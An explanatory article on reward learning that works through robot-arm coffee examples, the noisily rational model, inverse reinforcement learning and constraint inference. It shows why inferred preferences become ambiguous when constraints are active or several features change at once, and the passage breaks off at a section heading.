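# Why inferred preferences become less reliable as objectives, constraints and people multiply

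## How a machine infers preferences from feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence can be a push on a robot's arm, a choice between two chatbot answers, or an edit to a drafted email. People find it hard to write a goal that covers every case, and much easier to react to something a machine has just done. But a reaction doesn't reveal the reason for it. Sometimes only one reason is plausible. When many objectives, constraints or people affect the same choice, there may be dozens, and the machine is more likely to settle on a wrong one.

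### One push, many motives

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its planned path goes over a laptop. A person takes hold of the arm and pushes it away. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), ten people did this with a real robot arm. The robot described its behaviour by features, which are measurable quantities scaled from 0 to 1, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. It had to infer only how much the laptop mattered to the person, so the push could hardly be misread.

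Now suppose the robot tracks three features. In invented numbers, the push increases the cup's distance from the laptop by 0.6, its distance from the table edge by 0.4, and the length of the path by 0.2. The person's motive was probably to keep the coffee away from the laptop. But they might have wanted the cup further from the edge so that it wouldn't fall, or a longer route so that they had time to clear a space for it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe nearly the same situation and add the arm's posture to the features that a drag changes. They point out that extra objects make the problem worse, because the drag doesn't show which object mattered, or whether it mattered because of what it was or because of its state (full or empty, for example).

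The person may also have had more than one motive. They may have cared about just one of the laptop, the edge and the longer route, about any two of them, or about all three, which makes 7 possibilities. In general, $n$ possible motives allow $2^n - 1$ non-empty combinations. Including the arm's posture and the cup's height, tilt, speed and distance from the person brings the total to eight motives and 255 combinations. This count doesn't include how strongly the person cared about each motive.

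### Reward weights

Reward weights are the usual way to put strength back in. Each weight is a number for how much the person cares about one feature, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\xi) = w_{\text{laptop}}\,\phi_{\text{laptop}}(\xi) + w_{\text{edge}}\,\phi_{\text{edge}}(\xi) + w_{\text{path}}\,\phi_{\text{path}}(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and each $\phi$ is the value of a feature along it. A positive weight means the person wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means they want less. The robot estimates the weights and then plans the path with the highest reward. Learning weights is more useful than just copying the corrected motion because the robot can apply them elsewhere. Losey and colleagues note that a robot that people have corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second table. However, if the robot gets a weight wrong,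 it will repeat the mistake elsewhere too.

The push changes the reward by $0.6\,w_{\text{laptop}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{edge}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{path}}$. If the person pushed because they thought the new path was better, this sum must be positive. That is all the push establishes, and very different people satisfy it:

| What the person cares about | Laptop weight | Edge weight | Path weight | Reward gained from the push |
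|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only the edge | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only a longer route | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Laptop and edge equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The laptop, but dislikes long routes | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row shows a person who accepted a longer path to save the laptop. A learner that assumed the person wanted every change made by the push would get the sign of the path-length weight wrong.

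### The noisily rational model

People also make mistakes, so a learner needs some way to allow for a push that was clumsy or a choice made in a hurry. The standard assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. Researchers call this the noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to treat many kinds of feedback as one kind of thing, a choice from a set of options $C$:

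$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. The set $C$ includes the options the person could have chosen but didn't. Often nobody observes this set, so the designer has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

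With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and which is the usual basis for training chatbots on human choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)])}$$

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from a person's choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, multiplies each by the probability of that choice under those weights, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

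In the cup example, suppose there are only three candidates: a person who cares only about the laptop, one who cares only about the edge, and one who cares only about a longer route. Each gives that concern a weight of 1, all three start out equally likely, and $\beta = 5$. The laptop person would prefer the pushed path to the planned one with probability 0.95, the edge person with probability 0.88, and the long-route person with probability 0.73. After the push, the learner's probabilities are 37%, 34% and 29%, which are still close to a third each, so a single push has taught it very little.

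*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person who followed the model's formula exactly would have to know the reward of every option perfectly. Under the model, people make errors only when choosing between options, not when judging them, so it fits poorly when a person has misjudged where the cup will end up.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, such as by guiding a robot arm from start to finish. Inferring a reward from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The person chooses one path from all those they could have shown, so a single demonstration is evidence against a great many alternatives.

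In a comparison, a person chooses between two paths or two answers. Comparisons are easy to give, but they provide information only about features that differ between the two options. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. When a person picks the path that avoids the rug, the learner can rule out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. It learns nothing about whether the person cares about reaching the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration does provide information about the goal, because the person could have shown a path that missed it.

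A correction changes a proposed behaviour into one the person likes better. A push on a robot arm happens at one moment, but the reward depends on the whole path, so the learner must first turn the push into a path. Losey and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly around the push to get the path the person presumably intended. They then shift the weights according to the difference between the two paths' features.

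A learner could treat the push as the best one available, chosen over every other possible push, or it could assume only that the new path is better than the old one. The second assumption makes the correction a comparison, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies again. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make the second assumption because a correction may be an acceptable recovery from a bad position but far from the person's ideal. They tested it on 876 corrections from 120 people and found that pairs ranking the corrected motion above the planned motion worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal. The moments leading up to the intervention were also informative, especially for predicting when people would step in.

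Text edits can also be read in more than one way. When someone fixes a drafted email, a model could copy the new version, learn that the new version is better than the old one, or use the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the old one was. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study all three readings in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Copying the edited text goes wrong when the user fixed only part of the draft before sending it, but the comparison still holds because the draft did improve.

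When people choose without error, each of these kinds of feedback gives inequalities on the weights, like the one for the push. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these inequalities to put the kinds of feedback on a common scale. Each inequality rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the volume left over measures how much remains ambiguous. A comparison or a correction gives one inequality, while a demonstration gives many.

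### Three ways a setting becomes crowded

More objectives, more constraints and more people each disturb a different part of the noisily rational formula.

Each new objective adds another weight. If the person also cares about the arm's posture, the learner has to estimate four weights instead of three from the same push.

More constraints mean fewer options in $C$. If there is a vase on the far side of the laptop, the person can push the arm only until it hits the vase. When the push stops there, at an extra distance of 0.6, the vase is an active constraint, which is a limit that the behaviour reaches exactly. The person may have wanted only 0.6, or they might have gone on to 0.9 if the vase hadn't been there.

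When several people give feedback, there is more than one set of weights. Suppose the laptop's owner pushes the cup away from the laptop, and a colleague, who has papers spread over the middle of the table, pushes it back. The formula has only one $w$, so if the robot's log doesn't record who pushed, the learner will try to fit the same $w$ to both pushes. The identity of the person pushing is then an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's feedback but is absent from the data.

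### Slow to settle, or impossible to settle

It is tempting to think that more feedback will sort all this out. Whether it will depends on why the motive is unclear.

Repeating the same push slowly helps the learner distinguish between the three candidates with weights of 1. After ten pushes, its probability for the laptop rises from 37% to about 65%, while the edge falls to 30% and the longer route to 5%. Repetition doesn't help it distinguish between the first three people in the table, whose weights are 1, 1.5 and 3. Each of them gains exactly 0.6 from the push, so each would prefer the pushed path with the same probability, 0.95. The learner therefore still assigns each of them a probability of one third, however many times the push is repeated.

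The economist Tjalling Koopmans named this problem in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). A quantity is identifiable if it could in principle be recovered from unlimited data of a given kind. His example was a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities sold. Each observation is a point where a supply line crosses a demand line, and both lines shift for unobserved reasons. Infinitely many pairs of lines fit the points equally well, however many points there are. But if rainfall shifts supply without affecting demand, an economist who also records rainfall can work out the demand line. Moving the laptop to the middle of the table would help the robot in the same way, because a push away from the laptop would no longer take the cup further from the edge.

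Manski (2024) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more observations reduce statistical problems but not identification problems, which only a different kind of data or a stronger assumption can remedy. Fixing every weight at 1 was a stronger assumption, and it is why the learner seemed to make progress from the ten pushes. If that assumption is false, the learner becomes confident in the wrong preferences.

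Some failures to identify a unique reward don't matter. In the noisily rational formula, doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the robot would plan the same path either way. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity, which is a matter of units, from ambiguity between rewards that agree about the present environment but would disagree about another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider ambiguity harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application.

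The distinction also affects which feedback is worth collecting. Larian and colleagues tested each kind of feedback separately in a small simulated grid. When the learner received only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank any two paths, while a demonstration or correction only compares a path with others that have the same starting point. Even unlimited feedback can leave the weights undetermined if the layout of the environment never lets the relevant features vary separately.

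### Six explanations and three questions

Researchers have offered at least six explanations of why inferred preferences get less reliable in crowded settings:

1. Active constraints hide what a person wants, because someone who has reached a limit may behave the same way whether they wanted slightly more or a great deal more.
2. One correction changes several features at once, and the learner gives weight to changes that the person made by accident.
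3. The learner has a wrong model of the person, who may choose in ways the formula doesn't allow for or care about something that isn't among the features (a false assumption of this sort is called misspecification).
4. Feedback comes from several people, and there may be no single preference behind it to recover.
5. Language models lose track of requirements as the number of requirements grows, even with all of them in plain view.
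6. Instructions conflict and nobody has decided which should win, so the right answer is undefined.

More than one of these can be true of the same robot and the same table. They part on three questions.

Added objectives and constraints might hide a person's preferences or expose them. The vase might hide how far the person would have pushed without it, but it might also force them to risk the vase for the sake of the laptop, which would reveal a good deal about how they value the two.

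*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the idea that people attend to some features more than others while they demonstrate a task, and has the robot ask them for more demonstrations where the evidence is thin. Asking ought to recover the motive behind a correction if the person had a clear motive that their behaviour failed to convey. It is less obvious what the robot should ask when the laptop's owner and the colleague want different things.

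A misread motive can lead to bad behaviour when circumstances change. If a laptop always sits near the edge of a table, a robot that has wrongly learned to avoid the edge will also keep coffee off the laptop. Nobody will notice the mistake until someone moves the laptop.

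## Explanation one: active constraints hide what a person wants

If inferred preferences go wrong because of limits like the vase, the person's behaviour doesn't depend on what the learner is trying to find out, so better algorithms and more data won't help. Researchers have developed this argument most fully for inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches an expert act over many steps. The argument starts from a problem that exists even without constraints.

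### Many rewards fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) optimal. They found that many rewards do so for any policy, always including the reward that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but they fit because every policy is equally good if nothing matters. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This lets the learner choose a reward, but a person with mild preferences could have behaved in exactly the same way.

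Some of the surplus rewards are the true reward in another form. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to construct them with a method now called potential shaping. The method assigns each state of the world a number, its potential, and adds a bonus to each move equal to the new state's potential minus the old state's. If the middle of the table has potential 5 and the coffee tray has potential 8, moving the cup from the middle to the tray earns an extra 3, and moving it back loses 3. When the bonuses along any path are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel.

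Most of this literature also discounts the future, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\gamma\,\eta(s') - \eta(s)$, where $\eta$ is the potential, and the discounted bonuses over an endless path add up to $-\eta(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy starting there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can alter which policy is best.

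### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who never makes mistakes is surprisingly uninformative. They show which option is best in each state, but not by how much. A noisy expert is better, because the frequencies of their choices measure the strength of their preferences. For a single choice between A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula can be turned around:

$$R(A) - R(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

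With $\beta = 1$, a person who picks A 75% of the time has a reward gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and a person who picks A 88% of the time has a gap of about 2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, extended this to whole sequences of choices. Their expert maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of the choices, a standard measure of randomness, multiplied by a number $\lambda$. An expert of this kind is called entropy-regularised, and behaves much like the noisily rational person, with $\lambda$ in the place of $1/\beta$. Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy $\pi$ exactly, along with $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Then the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

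$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The learner can calculate the $\lambda \ln \pi$ term directly from the behaviour. The rest is a potential-shaping term, where $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Under the theorem, $v$ can take any values.

Counting unknowns helps explain the result. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The choice frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so each state supplies only three independent numbers, or 300 in all. The missing 100 are the values of the states, so the learner can't tell whether an action is attractive in itself or because of where it leads. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove this ambiguity, leaving only a constant undetermined.

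In a fixed environment, the learner can recover everything about the expert's reward except shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour in that environment.

### What an active constraint adds

Constraints make it harder to infer what a person wants. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out exactly which rewards fit the behavior of an expert who must also obey constraints that the learner knows.

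They describe behaviour by a list $\mu$, which gives the discounted share of time the expert spends on each pair of state and action. Each constraint has a list of costs $\Psi_i$, one for each pair, and a budget $b_i$. The expert must keep the average cost, $\Psi_i^\top \mu$, at or below the budget. Within those limits they maximise $r^\top\mu - f(\mu)$, where $f$ is a convex penalty, such as minus the entropy. The theorem is that $\mu$ is optimal for a reward $r$ if and only if

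$$r \in \partial f(\mu) + \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{C}(\mu) + \mathcal{E}(\mu)$$

The plus signs mean that $r$ is a sum of one element from each set:

- $\partial f(\mu)$ is the part that the behaviour reveals (formally, the subdifferential of $f$, which is its gradient wherever it has one). With entropy, this is the logarithm of the choice frequencies, as in Cao and colleagues' result.
- $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the potential-shaping terms. If a shaping term belongs to it, so does its negative.
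- $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$ contains the costs of the active constraints, each multiplied by any number that is zero or more.
- $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$ covers actions that the expert never takes, whose rewards could be any amount lower. An entropy-regularised expert takes every action occasionally, so this set contains only zero.

Only the third set is new. If a limit on some quantity is active, the person's reward for that quantity could be any amount higher without changing their behaviour, because the limit prevents them from getting more of it. If the reward were low enough, though, the person would choose to stop short of the limit. Their behaviour therefore puts a lower bound on the reward but no upper bound.

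An active constraint doesn't always create new ambiguity. If every action counts equally toward the limit, the constraint only shifts every reward by the same constant, and such a shift was already undetectable. A limit that the person doesn't reach, such as an obstacle nobody comes near, adds no ambiguity either. The explanation can therefore account for failures in crowded settings only if people actually reach the extra limits.

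Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the one-sided ambiguity of $\mathcal{E}$ can arise without a safety constraint. They consider a person choosing between two actions worth 0 and 2, and replace entropy with a milder penalty, half the sum of the squared frequencies. This person always takes the better action. The learner can conclude only that the actions differ in value by at least 1, because frequencies can't exceed 100% and that limit is also active.

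### One cap hides how much

The main example has one state, two actions and one cap. The first action is worth 0 to the person and the second is worth 2, with $\lambda = 1$, so the true gap is 2. The cap limits the second action to three quarters of the choices.

Suppose a person can send the coffee robot either through the corridor or past the windows, and strongly prefers the windows. Without a limit, they would choose the windows 88% of the time, but the building manager allows at most 75%, so they choose them 75% of the time. A learner that infers the reward gap from that 75% gets $\ln 3$, about 1.10, which is only a little over half the true gap.

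If the learner knows about the cap, it can avoid this particular error, but it can't recover the 2:

| True gap in reward | Share of second action without the cap | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

Any gap of $\ln 3$ or more produces the same behaviour. The learner already has the exact frequencies, so observing more trips would only confirm the 75%. In Manski's terms, this is an identification problem rather than a statistical one.

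The learner might instead ignore the cap and accept the estimate of 1.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a strictly convex penalty such as the entropy one, a constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert with a modified reward that includes a penalty for each active constraint. Here the penalty on the second action is $2 - \ln 3$, or about 0.90. A robot with the modified reward will therefore reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly as long as the cap stays at 75%. If the manager lifts the cap, the person will switch to 88% but the robot will stay at 75%. The learner must also be able to represent the modified reward, which it may not be if it considers only a few features.

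### Two caps can hide which

With one cap, the learner at least knows which action the person prefers. It can lose that as well when there are more caps.

Suppose there are three actions, with a cap of 0.5 on the second and 0.4 on the third, and the person reaches both. They take the first action with the remaining probability of 0.1. By the same theorem, the behaviour establishes only two inequalities:

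$$r_2 - r_1 \ge \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = \ln 5 \approx 1.61 \qquad\qquad r_3 - r_1 \ge \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Neither of them compares the second action with the third. One person might value the three actions at 0, 5 and 2, and another at 0, 2 and 5. Their favourites differ, but both will choose the actions with frequencies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A learner that ignored the caps would infer from these frequencies that everyone slightly prefers the second action to the third, by $\ln(5/4)$, or about 0.22. For the second person, this estimate would be off by more than 3 and have the order backwards. The building manager's caps determined which action was more common.

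The problem grows quickly with the number of capped actions. If ten actions are all at their caps and an eleventh takes up the remainder, each of the ten gaps has a minimum but no maximum, so all 3,628,800 rankings of the ten fit the behaviour equally well.

A ban hides more than a cap does. Someone banned from the freight lift behaves the same whether they would love or hate to use it. In the theorem's terms, $\mathcal{C}$ lets the reward for the lift rise and $\mathcal{E}$ lets it fall, so the behaviour gives no information about that reward in either direction.

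In these examples, the learner knows the constraints, the layout, the amount of noise and the exact frequencies, and the person is a perfect optimiser of the kind the learner assumes. Most errors in reward learning might disappear under such conditions, but this one remains.

### Is it a rule or a taste?

The learner often isn't given the constraints. When a person avoids a corridor, it has to infer whether the corridor is off limits or the person just dislikes it.

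*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the choice matters with a small example. The shortest route to a goal is worth 10 and passes a particular spot. The next shortest is worth 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the route worth 9. The spot may be forbidden, or the expert may dislike it enough to reduce the shorter route's value by 1.5, to 8.5. Both explanations fit every observation. But if the longer route's value fell to 8, an expert who was obeying a rule would still take it, while one who merely disliked the spot would switch to the shorter route.

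Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer constraints from demonstrations. As Liu and colleagues explain, different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume that the learner already knows the reward. If an expert then passes up some of that reward, the learner can infer that a constraint stopped them. But this assumes what reward learning is supposed to discover, and if the designer leaves one of the expert's dislikes out of the reward, the learner will mistake it for a constraint.

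### Choosing the likeliest rules

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They start with the noisily rational formula and a known reward, and treat all sets of rules as equally probable in advance. If $K$ is a set of rules that none of the $N$ demonstrated paths breaks, the probability of seeing those demonstrations is

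$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid K) = \frac{1}{Z(K)^N}\prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}$$

Here $Z(K)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all paths $K$ permits. The reward is fixed, so the product at the end never changes, and the only way to raise the probability is to shrink $Z(K)$ by forbidding more paths. The best single rule forbids the paths the person would have been most likely to take, without forbidding any they did take.

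This formula has no rule for when to stop adding constraints. Suppose a person has four routes, and the known reward implies that they'd use them 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. In every demonstration they take the 30% route. Forbidding the 50% route raises the probability of each demonstration from 0.3 to 0.6. Forbidding the 15% route as well raises it to 0.86, and forbidding the 5% route too raises it to 1. The best fit is always to forbid everything the person didn't do, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge.

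They avoid this by adding one simple rule at a time, always the one that eliminates the most remaining probability, and stopping when the improvement falls to a chosen threshold. They measure improvement by the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the observed frequencies. In the four-route example, the three rules reduce the divergence by 0.69, 0.36 and 0.15. The learner would infer one rule with a threshold of 0.5, two with 0.2, and all three with 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used for their main results. The data are the same each time, so the number of rules depends partly on the threshold the designer chooses.

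Liu and colleagues illustrate the preference for a small set of rules with three different forbidden regions that all fit one demonstrated path. Only the middle region explains why the expert took a detour, so a learner that prefers minimal constraints will choose that one. This is a sensible guess, but the demonstration gives no evidence that the other two regions are open. Real workplaces have many rules that nobody is tempted to break. Because these rules don't affect behaviour, such a learner will treat them as if they didn't exist.

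Scobee and Sastry found this problem in their own test. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The algorithm also inferred rules that didn't exist, more often when there were few demonstrations or the threshold was low. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of its rules were false even though its predictions closely matched the observed behaviour, so a good fit is poor evidence that the rules are right.

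They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear.

Some of these errors are statistical. A noisily rational person eventually takes every permitted route, even the 5% one, so enough demonstrations will show which routes are forbidden if the learner has the correct reward and noise model. If the reward is unknown, a route that nobody takes could be forbidden or just very unpleasant, and no number of demonstrations can show which.

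Crowding also makes the search harder. The 81 squares of that grid allow $2^{81}$ combinations of forbidden squares, which is more than a trillion trillion. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the search for the smallest set that best explains the demonstrations as intractable, so researchers fall back on greedy methods. Scobee and Sastry prove that, at every stage, the rules their method has chosen eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The guarantee covers how well the rules explain the behaviour, but not whether they're the true ones.

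### Newer ways to infer constraints

Recent methods learn much more from the same demonstrations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a learner that compares the expert's actions with alternatives. The learner first uses the demonstrations to learn how the system moves. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly at random, and predicts the results. If a variation would have received more reward than the expert's actions, the learner marks it as probably forbidden.

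The reasoning holds when the expert's behaviour is globally optimal. Such an expert would have taken a better alternative if one had been allowed, so, as they prove, every better alternative must break a constraint somewhere. The estimate of "better" also has to include what happens after the short stretch ends, because otherwise a variation could look good by collecting reward early and leaving the system in a worse position.

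In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that this method inferred overlapped the real ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425, even though it had additional data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method's policies broke the constraints 35% to 97% less often than the earlier method's.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps too. When the learner was given the fact that a boundary existed but not its position, it estimated the position from one demonstration as −2.98 for a simulated running robot, where the true value was −3. For another simulated robot, it estimated −2.05 for a boundary that was also at −3. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. People rarely act optimally, and if someone never thought of a better route, this method would infer that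 the route is forbidden.

The main method also assumes a known reward, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. They need the reward to decide which alternatives were better, so the improvement is in finding rules when the person's tastes are already known.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers preferences and constraints together, using demonstrations from several people who have different preferences but face the same constraints. The method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and infers one set of constraints for everybody. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) similarly infers a constraint that one or more experts respect across several tasks. The approach makes sense when people's tastes vary, but if everyone in the office dislikes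 the same corridor, their behaviour will look just as it would if a rule kept them out of it.

A designer could have the learner treat every constraint as a penalty instead of learning explicit constraints. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. By their bounds, learning explicit constraints takes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples as learning penalties, or 100 times as many when $\gamma$ is 0.9. But when they transferred the learned penalties and constraints to grids with larger rewards at the goal and less predictable movement, only the penalties led to unsafe policies.

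That favours inferring constraints where safety is at stake, but the experts in those tests really were obeying prohibitions. A robot that mistakes a preference for a prohibition will refuse a route that the person would accept if the alternatives were bad enough.

### Can a simpler reward rescue the inference?

A good objection is that the theorem allows every action in every state to have its own unrelated reward, and nobody's preferences are that arbitrary. A person who likes the cup to be far from the laptop likes it on every route, including routes that no limit affects. The learner could work out the weight from those unaffected routes.

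A person's preferences can often still be recovered when a constraint is active. Suppose there are three routes, whose distances from the laptop are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward is a weight $w$ times the distance. The person's true weight is 2, so without limits they would choose the routes 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the furthest route is capped at 40%, they divide the other 60% between the remaining two, choosing them 16% and 44% of the time. The cap doesn't change the ratio between those two frequencies, which is about 2.72. Its logarithm is 1, and this must equal $0.5w$ because the two distances differ by 0.5, so we still recover the true weight of 2.

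Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general test for when this works. Let the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ be the features, so that every reward the learner considers has the form $\Phi w$. Let $\Xi$ be a matrix that contains all the shaping directions and the costs of all the constraints. With entropy regularisation, the learner can recover the person's reward exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi, \Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

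The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The condition means that no weighted combination of features equals a mixture of shaping terms and constraint costs, unless that combination is zero everywhere. A designer who knows the layout and the constraints can easily check this in advance.

The condition gets harder to satisfy as constraints accumulate. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $nm$ directions in total. Shaping uses up $n$ of them and each independent constraint uses up one more, so $k$ constraints leave room for at most $nm - n - k$ independent features. For a single choice among ten options, a learner with three features can meet the condition with at most six caps. Even with six or fewer, it fails if the features rise and fall together on the options that remain free. More objectives mean more features, which leaves room for fewer constraints.

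In the three-route example, the learner could infer the weight of one feature despite one cap. Suppose the building manager also limits the middle route to 40%, so that the person now chooses the three routes 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The learner can now infer only that $w$ is at least 1.39. This still shows that the person likes distance from the laptop, which the learner couldn't have inferred if the three routes had unrelated rewards. A simple reward therefore reduces the information lost to caps, even when it can't prevent the loss entirely.

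The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary because it counts every constraint, though only active ones hide what a person wants. A designer who knows which limits the person has reached could leave out the rest. Restricting the features is also an assumption, like fixing every weight at 1, and if it's false, the learner may recover a unique reward that is wrong.

In the cup and vase example, no counting is needed to show that the condition fails. The vase limits how far the person can move the cup from the laptop, and that distance is also a feature they may care about. The constraint and the feature therefore share the same column, so a push that ends at the vase gives only a minimum for the weight the person puts on distance from the laptop.

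## Explanation two: one correction changes several things at once

Without the vase, the person can push the cup as far from the laptop as they like, but the push still moves the cup further from the table edge and lengthens its path. According to the second explanation, the inference goes wrong because a robot that can't tell which of these changes the person wanted gives some weight to all of them. Each feature added to the robot's list is another that a push can change by accident.

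Features change together for two reasons. One is geometry, as when the laptop sits near the edge. The other is that a robot arm with seven joints is awkward to steer by hand, so a person who only wants to lower a cup may tilt it as well. The robot then changes weights that the person had no complaint about, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. The person has to push again to undo those changes.

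### From a push to new weights

The all-at-once rule first appeared in 2017, in a conference paper by Andrea Bajcsy, Losey and others. It has four steps:

1. The robot records the push as a force at one moment of its planned path, $\xi_r$.
2. It bends this path into the intended one, $\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1}U$. Here $U$ lists the force at every moment and is zero except during the push. The number $\mu$ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the bend over neighbouring points while both ends stay where they were.
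3. It measures the features along both paths and subtracts, $\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)$.
4. It shifts the weights in the direction of that difference.

The fourth step comes from the noisily rational model, with an added penalty for effort:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, w) \approx \exp\left(w\cdot\Delta\Phi - \lambda\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

The exact probability would require a sum over every path the person could have wanted. That takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues use this approximation. They also assume that the true weights probably lie near the robot's starting estimate $\hat w$, following a bell curve with variance $\alpha$. After the first push, the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

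$$w\cdot\Delta\Phi - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w - \hat w\rVert^2$$

The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$$

So $\alpha$ works as a step size, and each later push adds its own $\alpha\,\Delta\Phi$.

In the coffee example, the components of $\Delta\Phi$ are 0.6 for the laptop, 0.4 for the edge and 0.2 for the path length. If the robot starts with every weight at zero and the step size is 1, those three numbers become its weights. It will keep coffee away from laptops, but it will also avoid table edges and take long routes for their own sake.

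Doubling all the weights wouldn't change the robot's plans, so the useful comparison is between directions. The cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the person cared only about the laptop, the cosine is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2+0.2^2}} \approx 0.80$$

If they cared only about the edge, it is 0.53.

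### Updating only the biggest change

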